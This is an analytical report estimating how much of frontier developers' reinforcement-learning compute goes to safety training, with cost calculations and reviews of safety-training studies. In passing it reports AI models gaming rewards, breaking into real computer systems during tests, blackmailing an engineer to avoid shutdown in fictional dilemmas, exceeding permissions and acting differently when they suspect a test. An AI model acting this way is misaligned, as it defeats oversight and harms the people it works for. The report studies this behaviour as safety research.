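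The team also tested a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematical text, using 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with lower loss again performed better after RL, and those with longer pretraining improved faster during RL. This supports the two terms of the formula, but the test used a single model size and didn't look for the best split between pretraining and RL. Other evidence is limited. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found regular relationships between training compute and the best model size, but also noted that few studies of RL scaling exist. The chess result makes it plausible that a rational developer would raise RL's share of compute as its budget grows, but it doesn't establish what that share would be for a frontier model.

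### A range for late 2026

For the largest developers' main reasoning models, RL probably takes between 10% and 150% as much chip time as pretraining. The lower end is based on DeepSeek, whose post-training compute passed 10% of its pretraining compute a year ago, with far fewer chips than its American competitors had. The upper end allows for some growth beyond the parity that xAI claimed for Grok 4. Composer 1.5 shows that a ratio above 100% is possible, but it is weak evidence about general models because it is a specialist model built on a base that took less compute to pretrain. Pretraining at OpenAI is also progressing quickly again, which is a reason not to set the upper end much higher.

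Measured in FLOP, the range is lower, at 5% to 75%, because an hour of RL does half as much arithmetic as an hour of pretraining at the midpoints of Epoch AI's utilization ranges.

These numbers also depend on what a developer counts. Patel and AJ knew of at least one lab that generated training data on idle chips it otherwise used to serve customers, and the lab could regard that compute as free. They also noted that RL can continue after a model's release, so the ratio for one base model can keep rising for months. Counting failed experiments would raise the compute totals for both RL and pretraining by unknown amounts.

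We can be fairly confident that RL has grown well beyond 1% of pretraining compute at the largest developers. This is consistent with statements from three companies, Amodei's account of what the industry was trying to do, and the large gains that reasoning models made while OpenAI's pretraining loss did not change. Where the ratio falls within the range is very uncertain, and 20% would fit the evidence about as well as 100%. Two of the three companies are much smaller than OpenAI or Google, and the third gave a comparison without publishing the amounts behind it.

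## What can be said about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI don't appear to publish what share of their post-training compute goes to safety. They also withhold the figures that made an estimate possible for DeepSeek-R1, such as the number of safety prompts and training steps. Outsiders can only put rough bounds on the share by combining what the companies disclose about their methods with guesses about the size of their runs. Under mid-range assumptions, safety takes about 0.25% of the compute in a large RL run, but the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

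### What the companies disclose

The system cards that companies publish with most new models give test results in detail but describe training only in general terms. Safety frameworks, in which a company sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, are no more informative about compute. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, sets the goal that its models should not cause harm on their own and should behave in line with their constitution. This goal describes a result, which a company could pursue with a lot of training compute or very little.

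The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by Stanford researchers, scores developers on how much they disclose. The December 2025 edition covers the largest sources of training data and the purpose of any synthetic data. A developer can earn the point for purpose by answering that it uses one model to generate instruction-tuning data and another to generate responses for people to rank. That answer isn't enough to calculate safety's share of post-training compute. The scores are also a poor guide to what outsiders can calculate. DeepSeek earned only 4 of the first 15 points in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, but its papers on R1 contain enough information to estimate the share.

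Of the four companies, Anthropic has come closest to saying how much post-training compute goes to safety. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. It also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers from inside the company.

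The 6% figure covers a single week, before Anthropic made several changes in response to security incidents it disclosed on 30 July. More importantly, it is a share of all research and development compute. The safety work could therefore include studying a model's internals or testing it for dangerous behaviour, neither of which trains the model that customers use.

### Research compute and training compute

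In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only 9.6% of that went to the final training runs of released models, including both pretraining and post-training. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Final training runs accounted for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

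These figures are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between runs and some jobs fail, so final runs probably account for more than 9.6% of the computation.

Suppose Anthropic divided its compute in 2026 as OpenAI did in 2024. About 10 of every 100 units would go to final runs, and if RL cost half as much as pretraining, about 3.3 of those 10 would be post-training. Safety work would take 6 of the 100 units, in final runs or elsewhere. The narrow share would be about 1% if only 0.03 of those 6 units were safety training for a released model, and about 30% if one unit were. Anthropic's figure is consistent with both, so it doesn't narrow the range.

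OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute in July 2023, when it set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, a problem it called superalignment. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the effort over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the 20%.

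Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, we wouldn't know what share of its post-training compute went to safety, because the promised compute was meant for research. The promise also applied to a fixed stock of compute, which soon became small compared with what OpenAI bought later. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year. If total compute had grown at that rate while the team received a constant amount equal to 20% of the 2023 level, the team's share would have fallen to about 0.7% by July 2026 (20% divided by 27, for three years of threefold growth).

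More recent proposals are also about research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the AI Futures Project wants minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. A company could meet such a minimum for safety research without adding any safety prompts to its RL run. In Gan's own economic model, a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. These results depend on how quickly one assumes safety research yields benefits.

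### How the companies train for safety

OpenAI's main published method for reasoning models is deliberative alignment, which it described in December 2024. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. It gives the model a prompt together with the written safety rules that apply, and the model writes a chain of thought about the rules and then an answer.
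2. A judge model, which also has the rules, scores the results. OpenAI keeps the good ones.
3. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what is left. The model has to learn to recall the rules by itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores the model's answers to safety prompts. It doesn't see the chain of thought, because OpenAI doesn't want to teach the model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

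The compute needed for the fine-tuning data depends on how many responses OpenAI discards. If the judge is as large as the model and OpenAI keeps one response in four, each token it keeps takes 16 FLOP per parameter to produce (2 to generate and 2 to judge, four times over) and 6 to train on. The total of 22 is about twice what a token of reinforcement learning takes, but the dataset can be far smaller. Adding prompts takes little work because nobody has to write the answers by hand, so a company using this method could have anywhere from tens of thousands of safety prompts to millions.

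Anthropic uses a wider mix. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the company describes training on documents about Claude's constitution, on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, on conversations about hard questions, and on RL environments that bear on safety. The amounts can be tiny. One dataset, in which users face an ethical dilemma and the model advises them, has just 3 million tokens. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, one pass through it takes

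3 million × 6 × 100 billion = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or about 4% of the estimate for R1's safety training. An earlier dataset of about 85 million tokens, made of scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, would take 5 × 10¹⁹.

The environments probably use much more compute, and their rollouts are getting longer. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, most of its alignment training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. It later found this insufficient for models that act as agents. An agent reads files, runs commands and tries again when something fails, so one rollout can be many times as long as a chat.

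Some of these environments are altered versions of capability tasks. Anthropic gave an example in its September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The company takes an existing task and makes it impossible for a legitimate reason, such as a missing permission. The model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. Under the convention of counting training by its purpose, these rollouts are safety training, even though they run in the same system as the original tasks and use about as much compute.

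A company that trains this way has no separate figure for safety compute to publish, but it could still count the training episodes that came from alignment environments. That should be easier than what Anthropic did for Claude Mythos 5, when it estimated that in about 0.025% of training episodes the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

The same assessment shows that developers sometimes leave safety training out of a model for reasons other than compute. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early alignment environments and one without them. The version without them was also penalized for asking needless questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic also had weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy,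 so it released the version without them, a decision it now considers a mistake. Anthropic had already used the compute to train a version with the environments, so it seems to have dropped them because it doubted their quality and effects.

Google and xAI disclose less. Google's model cards for Gemini list filtering of the training data, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human and critic-model feedback among its safety measures, but give no amounts. xAI's card for Grok 4 describes reinforcement learning with human feedback, verifiable rewards and grading by other models, and says that the company also trains the model to refuse. Both companies also use filters outside the model, which take compute each time someone uses the model but none during training.

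### Evidence on priorities in 2026

Companies' purchases give some idea of what they want their models to practise. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that more than 35 companies now sell RL environments. A copy of a website on which an agent can practise often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At that price, 200 to 900 sites would cost $4 million to $18 million. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers, and that OpenAI uses fewer but spends more on data overall. Demand is highest for coding environments, and Google has also mainly bought environments for coding and computer use.

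The companies' purchases of environments don't show how they divide training between capability and safety. A developer can turn an environment it already has into a safety environment, as Anthropic does, and may not want an outside supplier to see its hardest attacks. Environments are also reusable, so we can infer little from the price of one about how many rollouts the company will run in it.

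Google may be an exception to the rapid growth of RL. Kourabi and Patel think that Gemini 2.5 Pro's post-training compute at launch was less than 5% of its pretraining compute, and that the share for Gemini 3 was larger but still small compared with other labs' shares. If Google did as much safety training as its competitors, safety would make up a larger share of its post-training compute than of theirs, because its total was smaller.

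OpenAI distinguished between two kinds of RL in August 2026, when it held back some of its training over safety concerns. It paused what it called deployment-focused RL on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold for longer. Judging by its name, deployment-focused RL prepares a model for release, so it may contain most of the training in behaviour. OpenAI didn't give the size of either. If the frontier run took 80 units of compute and deployment-focused RL took 20, of which 2 were for safety, a company could truthfully report a safety share of 10% by counting only deployment-focused RL, or 2% by counting both.

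OpenAI also said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring can stop an agent that is about to break out of its test environment, but it doesn't by itself change what the model learns. It therefore doesn't belong in the narrow share, even though it may take far more compute than safety training.

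Much of Anthropic's safety effort this year went into fixing its capability training. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that flawed environments cause a disproportionate amount of misaligned behaviour. The worst are those in which a model can cheat, or can succeed only by cheating. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, for example by adding excessive disclaimers to score better on honesty. The company discarded three days of the RL run and resumed from an earlier point. If the run lasted 60 to 100 days, it discarded 3% to 5% of the run, which is more than R1's entire safety share.

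In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month because it had been making environments faster than it could check them. It flagged over 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and put them back only after repairs. After the incidents it disclosed in July, it also paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built a system to block attempts to escape. None of this work would add to the narrow share, since a repaired coding task still counts as capability RL, but it could change the model's behaviour as much as a new safety dataset would.

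Anthropic has also reassigned staff, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that in November the company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). These costly decisions are good evidence that safety has become a higher priority at Anthropic, but weak evidence about compute, because the chips that the delay frees could go to safety experiments, to customers or to more capability RL.

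### A bounded estimate

The following calculation is only an illustration, since none of the four companies has published the inputs. It uses the same formula as the estimate for R1 and assumes a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Each safety token takes 12 FLOP per parameter, 10 for training with a reference copy and 2 for a judge as large as the model.

For the RL run, the calculation assumes pretraining of 10²⁶ FLOP and takes RL to be 5%, 20% or 75% of that. The large RL run goes with the low case, because a larger total makes the safety share smaller. The number of safety prompts ranges from 50,000, about the size of the safety dataset for Nemotron 3 Super, to 2 million. The shortest rollouts are about as long as the general answers in R1's data, and the longest allow for agents that work through many steps. In the middle case, the safety compute is

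500,000 prompts × 16 rollouts × 5,000 tokens × 12 × 100 billion = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP,

which is 0.24% of a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column of the table shows how far the share moves if one assumption goes from its low to its high value while the others stay in the middle.

| Assumption | Low case | Middle case | High case | Share if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the RL run, in FLOP | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 0.06% to 0.96% |
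| Safety prompts, counting repeats | 50,000 | 500,000 | 2 million | 0.02% to 0.96% |
| Rollouts per prompt | 8 | 16 | 32 | 0.12% to 0.48% |
| Tokens per rollout | 1,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 0.07% to 0.72% |
| **Safety share of the run** | **0.001%** | **0.24%** | **23%** | |

The number of safety prompts affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 40, followed by the size of the run, which changes it by a factor of 15. This partly reflects how wide the assumed ranges are. The range for prompts is wide because published recipes show what smaller developers do, and a rich company that generates its prompts automatically could have far more.

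The low and high cases are both unlikely, because all four guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and combining them (as the square root of the sum of squares, on a logarithmic scale) gives a range of about 0.01% to 2.5%. If the model used 200 billion parameters per token and the run's total compute stayed the same, every share would double.

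Leaving out supervised training makes little difference. Even training on a billion tokens of constitutional documents would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1% of the safety compute in the middle case.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from RL environments, evaluations and other internal uses when it looked for further incidents, and this number allows a rough check on the scale. The assumed run in the middle case processes about 20 trillion tokens. If it had 481 million rollouts, each would average about 42,000 tokens, which is plausible for agents. The middle case's 8 million safety rollouts would be 1.7% of that total. The transcripts come from several models and many uses, so the check shows only that the assumed run isn't absurdly large or small.

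The calculation above assumes a fixed number of safety prompts, however long the run is. Safety's share would be higher if a company instead mixed safety environments into every batch, as NVIDIA does. If 5% of rollouts are for safety and each is a quarter as long as the others, safety gets about 1.3% of the tokens. If they are equally long, as with altered capability tasks, safety gets 5%. In the middle run, a 1.3% share would take about 2.7 million prompts at 5,000 tokens per rollout, which is more than the high case assumes.

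Anthropic says it has expanded its alignment environments since Mythos 5 and is still expanding them. But it also says its capability-focused RL mixes are increasing rapidly, so safety's share of post-training compute could be rising or falling.

The middle case's 4.8 × 10²² FLOP of safety rollouts would cost only about $270,000, assuming H100s run at 10% of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour. You's estimate of Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026 is just under $10 billion, or about $770 million a week. If half of that was for research and development, a 6% share for safety work would be about $23 million a week, enough to pay for these rollouts more than 80 times over. Ten times as many rollouts would still cost under $3 million. Designing good environments and checking that they don't teach the wrong lesson would probably be harder than paying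 for the rollouts, because that work takes skilled people and time.

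## Does safety training need as much compute as capability training?

A company could put as many researchers and as much care into safety as into mathematics and still use far less compute on safety. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests takes very little compute. In some experiments, training on a thousand examples or for a few minutes on eight chips removed most of the harmful answers. Training an agent to stay within its authorized limits through a long task may take more, because each practice attempt may be as long as an attempt in capability RL.

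### Why equal effort would not mean equal compute

Safety responses are usually short. In R1's supervised data, general answers averaged 1,420 tokens and reasoning answers about 6,500. If a developer ran equal numbers of safety rollouts at the first length and capability rollouts at the second, safety would get 18% of the tokens. If the capability rollouts were agentic tasks of 42,000 tokens each, safety would get about 3%.

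Many safety behaviours also rely on abilities the model already has. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had only been pretrained, and gave it no examples of reasoning about safety. The model earned reward for thinking about safety before it answered and for refusing requests labelled harmful, and lost reward for refusing harmless ones. It recognized harmful requests early in training, so it must have already learned a lot about what is dangerous from ordinary text. It then gradually stopped refusing harmless requests.

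Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, used the same hidden knowledge differently. Before each harmful prompt, they added a sentence telling the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. They recorded the refusals, filtered them with a second model, and trained the original model to give the same answers without the added sentence. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 35% to 9%. The researchers warn that the method may fail on a model with no earlier safety training.

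A little training can be enough to bring out reasoning too. The open model s1.1-32B learned to reason from about 1,000 worked solutions, and its average on three hard tests rose from 41% to 63%. Safety and capability training can therefore both have a large effect with a small dataset, but they differ in how much more training can add. A model that already refuses nearly every request on a safety test has almost nothing left to gain on that test, whereas o1 kept getting more accurate as OpenAI multiplied the compute for reinforcement learning.

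### Training too long against a learned reward

Much safety training relies on reward models, which developers can't optimize against for as long as they can against the programs that check answers in capability RL.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its scores, and then optimized a language model against the small ones. At every stage they could compare the small reward model's score, which was being optimized, with the large reward model's score, which was supposed to improve as a result.

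Both scores rose at first, but then the true score fell while the small reward model's score kept rising. A reward model's score reflects both real quality and error, and optimization selects for both. Early on, most high-scoring answers are better. Later, the language model writes answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and more and more of the gain in the reward model's score comes from error.

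For reinforcement learning, the true score followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the language model has moved from where it started (the square root of the KL divergence), and R is the gain in the true score. The constant α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β how fast the errors offset that rise. The gain peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and falls back to zero at log d = α/β, which is e (about 2.7) times as far from the start. If the formula holds over that range, a developer who trains to three times the best distance ends up with a model whose true score is lower than when training began.

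DeepSeek met the same problem and limited preference rewards to the last 400 steps of R1's training because more steps risked reward hacking. The stopping point can change, though. Gao and his colleagues found that the true score climbed higher before it fell when the reward model was larger or had more training data. A developer can also collect new judgments on its model's current answers and retrain the reward model. This costs more, but it would let safety training use more compute productively.

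Some safety rewards don't need a learned judge. *AlphaAlign* used a program that searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A model could pass this check by apologizing and then answering the harmful question anyway. The study's evaluation also began with the phrase check, so it could have missed some of these answers. NVIDIA's check for whether an agent had obeyed a hidden instruction is harder to fool, because it depends on what the agent did.

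### Large effects from small amounts of data

The full version of *AlphaAlign* added a reward for helpful answers to harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues trained on about 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless prompts, plus a small public set of borderline ones, and found that fewer than 200 steps were enough for large gains. They then tested the models with PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target model complies. Training reduced the attack's success rate against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 68% to 5%. That model's score on school mathematics rose by 4.4 points, but the score of a Llama model of the same size fell by 8.3.

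This training greatly improved the model's refusals with little compute. Relative to model size, it used about as much as R1's safety training. If the batch size of 16 counts prompts, 200 steps with 8 rollouts per prompt give 25,600 rollouts, or about 52 million tokens at the maximum length of 2,048 tokens per rollout. The algorithm also trains a second model to predict rewards, so each token takes about 18 FLOP per parameter, and the total is at most 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The same run would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as R1 does. R1's safety training took an estimated 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is less than 1% of its post-training compute.

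STAR-1, a 2025 dataset, is smaller still, with 1,000 examples. Its creators had a stronger model write reasoning about written safety policies and kept the best results. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) used these examples to train a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Its score on AttaQ, a test with adversarial questions, rose from 0.37 to 0.76 (1 is the safest), and its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell by less than two points. The same data raised the score of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02. Granite started out safer than the distilled model but finished with a lower score. The researchers suspect that the examples, which came from R1, are better suited to models related to R1.

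Lee and colleagues compared STAR-1 with their own method and with SafeChain, a much larger dataset of safety reasoning written by R1. The table gives the average, in percent, of three rates of harmful answers and one rate of refusing harmless requests, so lower is better.

| Model | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 45.3 | 41.9 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 | 37.6 | 25.6 | 17.4 |
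| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 31.6 | 20.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 29.4 | 15.4 | 4.5 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 50.2 | 45.8 | 47.7 | 42.2 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 43.7 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 39.1 | 33.7 | 13.6 | 19.1 |

In these results, the amount of safety data predicts little about how safe a model becomes. SafeChain made three of the four Qwen models less safe, even though it has far more examples than STAR-1. ThinkSafe used SafeChain's prompts with answers that each model had written itself, and did better than SafeChain on every model. On Qwen3-8B, the two sets of answers led to scores of 29.4 and 4.5.

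Anthropic found the same thing in tests that place a model in a fictional dilemma, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on 10,000 similar scenarios (about 30 million tokens) in which the assistant always did the right thing reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then had Claude write its answers under instructions to think carefully about its ethics, and removed the instructions before training. These answers gave reasons along with the right action, and training on them reduced the rate to 3%. Increasing the data to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

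The 3-million-token dataset of advice to users did equally well, although Claude itself is never tempted in it. The model trained on this data also behaved better than the others on a broader alignment test. In the last step of making the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so a developer could use nearly the same amount of compute and get different results. These experiments used small and medium-sized models, and the tests covered only a few kinds of misconduct.

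In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), Claude agents invented training methods for ten known problems, including deception, flattery and obeying planted instructions. Each method got about 30 minutes on one H200 chip and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Claude Sonnet 5 then trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in this way. With about 2,400 examples, the early version came close to the released model's scores on the ten problems. Published recipes for open models use a hundred to a thousand times as much alignment data.

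That comparison makes the job look easier than it is. The agents knew which ten problems they had to fix, while a company also has to worry about problems nobody has listed. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimize for a single test per problem, the improvement didn't generalize. The agents also tried roughly 150 methods for each problem, using about 75 chip-hours of training to find one winning run of half an hour. Counting only the compute in the final model's safety training would leave out nearly all of that search.

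### Where small amounts fall short

Capability training can undo earlier safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) found that s1.1-32B gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions, compared with 16.7% for the Qwen model it was trained from. The researchers then trained s1.1-32B for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They tried examples with a short fixed thought followed by a refusal, and examples with long reasoning taken from SafeChain.

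| Model | Harmful answers | Average on three reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B after direct refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain sample | 30.8% | 56.3% |

Training on the direct refusals cut harmful answers by 59.6 percentage points, but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. The SafeChain sample reduced reasoning ability less, but cut harmful answers by only about half as much (29.6 points according to the table in *Safety Tax*, 29.1 according to its text). On another reasoning model, LIMO, the same sample didn't reduce harmful answers.

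The two safety runs took 10 and 15 minutes on eight H200s, so compute clearly wasn't the obstacle. More passes through the same refusals would probably have damaged reasoning further. The reasoning training that eroded s1.1-32B's safety was also small, using about as many examples as it later took to make the model refuse. We therefore can't infer from this experiment whether a thousand times more capability training would require a thousand times more safety training.

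Reasoning data also harms safety less consistently than this result suggests. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-3B complied with rose from 10% to 20%, and the 7B version's rose from 13% to 25%. But they did not find this combination of worse safety and intact reasoning in the 14B version, in similar-sized models from Google and Mistral, or with a different mathematics dataset.

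Zhu and colleagues examined the internal activations of the two affected models to find the cause. After the training, a simple classifier could still tell harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy, so the models still recognized harmful requests, but recognizing them no longer led to refusal. The researchers found a direction in the activations that separates refusing from complying, and added a penalty to the reasoning training for movement along it. This restored safety in both models and left their reasoning scores intact. The method needed no separate safety stage, only 520 harmful prompts with paired replies to find the direction, so it would add very little to a count of safety compute.

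Reinforcement learning may restore safety with less harm to capability than imitation does. Jia and colleagues compared the two methods using the same STAR-1 prompts. For the 7B model distilled from R1, reinforcement learning raised the AttaQ score to 0.78, against 0.76 for imitation, and the scores on a second safety test were 0.66 and 0.59. The model trained with reinforcement learning also scored 2.7 points higher on the 2024 AIME exam, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. For Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning again produced the safer model, but that model was slightly worse at graduate-level science.

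More compute doesn't always make a model safer. Reinforcement learning on the smallest Qwen3 model took Lee and colleagues 21.3 hours, compared with about 3 hours for their own method, including data generation. The resulting model was less safe, with an average of 37.0 against 29.7 (lower is safer), and a little better at reasoning. The two studies used different models and rewards, and neither tested models above 8 billion parameters, so they don't show which method gives more safety for the same compute.

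All these experiments on erosion trained models to imitate reasoning examples. Large-scale capability RL could affect safety differently. Ai2's long RL run for Olmo 3.1, for instance, raised the model's safety score by about 15 points with no separate safety reward.

Anthropic has reported a case in which more of the same safety training soon stopped helping. In a scaled-down run, its researchers trained a smaller model on the chat-based alignment data that had proved insufficient for Claude 4 as an agent. The rate of misconduct fell slightly, then levelled off early.

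### What evaluation awareness shows about the amount

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They found that the rate at which a model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over a capability-focused RL run.

This shows that capability training can change a trait that matters for safety even when nobody is training for it. A model's suspicion that it is being tested also makes other results harder to trust. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and in 2% when it suspects a test. If the share of cases in which it suspects a test rises from 2% to 20.6%, its measured rate of misbehavior falls from 9.8% to 8.4%, although it is no safer. A small amount of safety training could look sufficient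 for the same reason.

The finding is much weaker evidence about how much safety training a model needs. The researchers didn't repeat the run with more safety training to see whether awareness rose more slowly, and it isn't obvious that it would. Training on artificial dilemmas might even teach a model to recognize them. The count also includes only suspicions that the model wrote down.

### Safety material before post-training

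Developers can also try to shape a model's dispositions before post-training begins. In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text about AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI systems made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved ones lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

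That study's post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so it didn't test whether the effect survives large-scale reinforcement learning (RL). In a closer test, Anthropic trained a small Claude model on documents about its constitution and then ran RL on it. The model kept its advantage over a version that hadn't seen the documents, but the RL rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. A harder test would be a long RL run on coding tasks with no reward for good conduct.

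The company has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and says that alignment improved. Those models also went through capability RL, so the effect probably persists after capability RL. But several other things changed at the same time, and there is no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the documents.

The content of the documents matters, as it does in later training. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a related method that trains models on such documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. The documents had to explain that the behaviour followed from the value, not just mention both. Models without this training often justified harmful actions by pointing to urgency or their own survival.

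Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI can use a lot of compute without counting toward the post-training share. If such documents made up 1% of the tokens in a pretraining run of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would use 10²⁴ FLOP, about 20 times the 4.8 × 10²² FLOP assumed for safety rollouts in the middle case for a large developer. If a company moved most of its alignment effort into pretraining, its narrow safety share would fall.

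### Refusals and long tasks

Most of the experiments with small datasets concern refusals or short dilemmas. A refusal takes only one reply, and a phrase list or a small judge model can grade it. Failures are also common in a model that hasn't had much safety training, so the developer can quickly collect examples to correct.

An agent that works for hours can exceed its permissions at any point, for example by reading a file it isn't allowed to open or bypassing a block to finish faster. A judge therefore has to check the whole record against what the user allowed. Most attempts may contain no violation, and an algorithm like GRPO learns nothing about limits from a group of attempts that all respect them.

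The table compares the compute needed to see 1,000 failures of each kind. The figures are for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, at 12 FLOP per parameter per token. The failure rates are guesses for illustration, and the 42,000-token length is the rough average used earlier for agentic rollouts.

| | Harmful request | Limits on a long task |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per rollout | 1,420 | 42,000 |
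| Rollouts that go wrong | 30% | 0.1% |
| Rollouts for 1,000 failures | about 3,300 | 1 million |
| Total tokens | 4.7 million | 42 billion |
| Compute, in FLOP | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10²² |

On these assumptions the long tasks take almost 9,000 times as much compute. Length accounts for a factor of 30, and the rarity of failures for a factor of 300. With 16 attempts per task, more than 98% of the groups would contain no violation.

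Developers can reduce the compute this takes. Anthropic's altered tasks, which the model can finish only by getting around a legitimate obstacle, make violations much more common. If 10% of attempts went wrong, 1,000 failures would take 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundred times less. A developer could also start each attempt from a saved state shortly before the point where the model might overstep, or add a penalty for overstepping to capability tasks it already plans to run.

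Good behaviour learned in training that takes less compute may also carry over to agentic work. The 3 million tokens of advice were ordinary chats, but training on them improved Claude's behaviour in tests where it acted as an agent. Anthropic got a further improvement by adding descriptions of tools to its harmlessness tasks, even though the tools were useless for the request. Neither kind of training required the model to complete a long task.

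Those tests offer the model an obvious chance to do wrong, while the pressure in a real task may build up over hundreds of steps. Claude models Anthropic trained after adopting these methods still broke into real computer systems during evaluations this year. The company also doesn't believe its methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that encourage cheating, and cheating learned there can spread to other behaviour. In that case the remedy is to fix the capability tasks, however much separate safety training the model gets.

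Testing also takes more compute for long tasks. To be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a violation. That takes about 4 million tokens for refusals, where replies are short, and 126 million for long tasks, which also require someone to set up realistic systems for the agent to work in. No public experiment appears to have varied the number of long rollouts used in safety training and measured how often the resulting agents committed violations.

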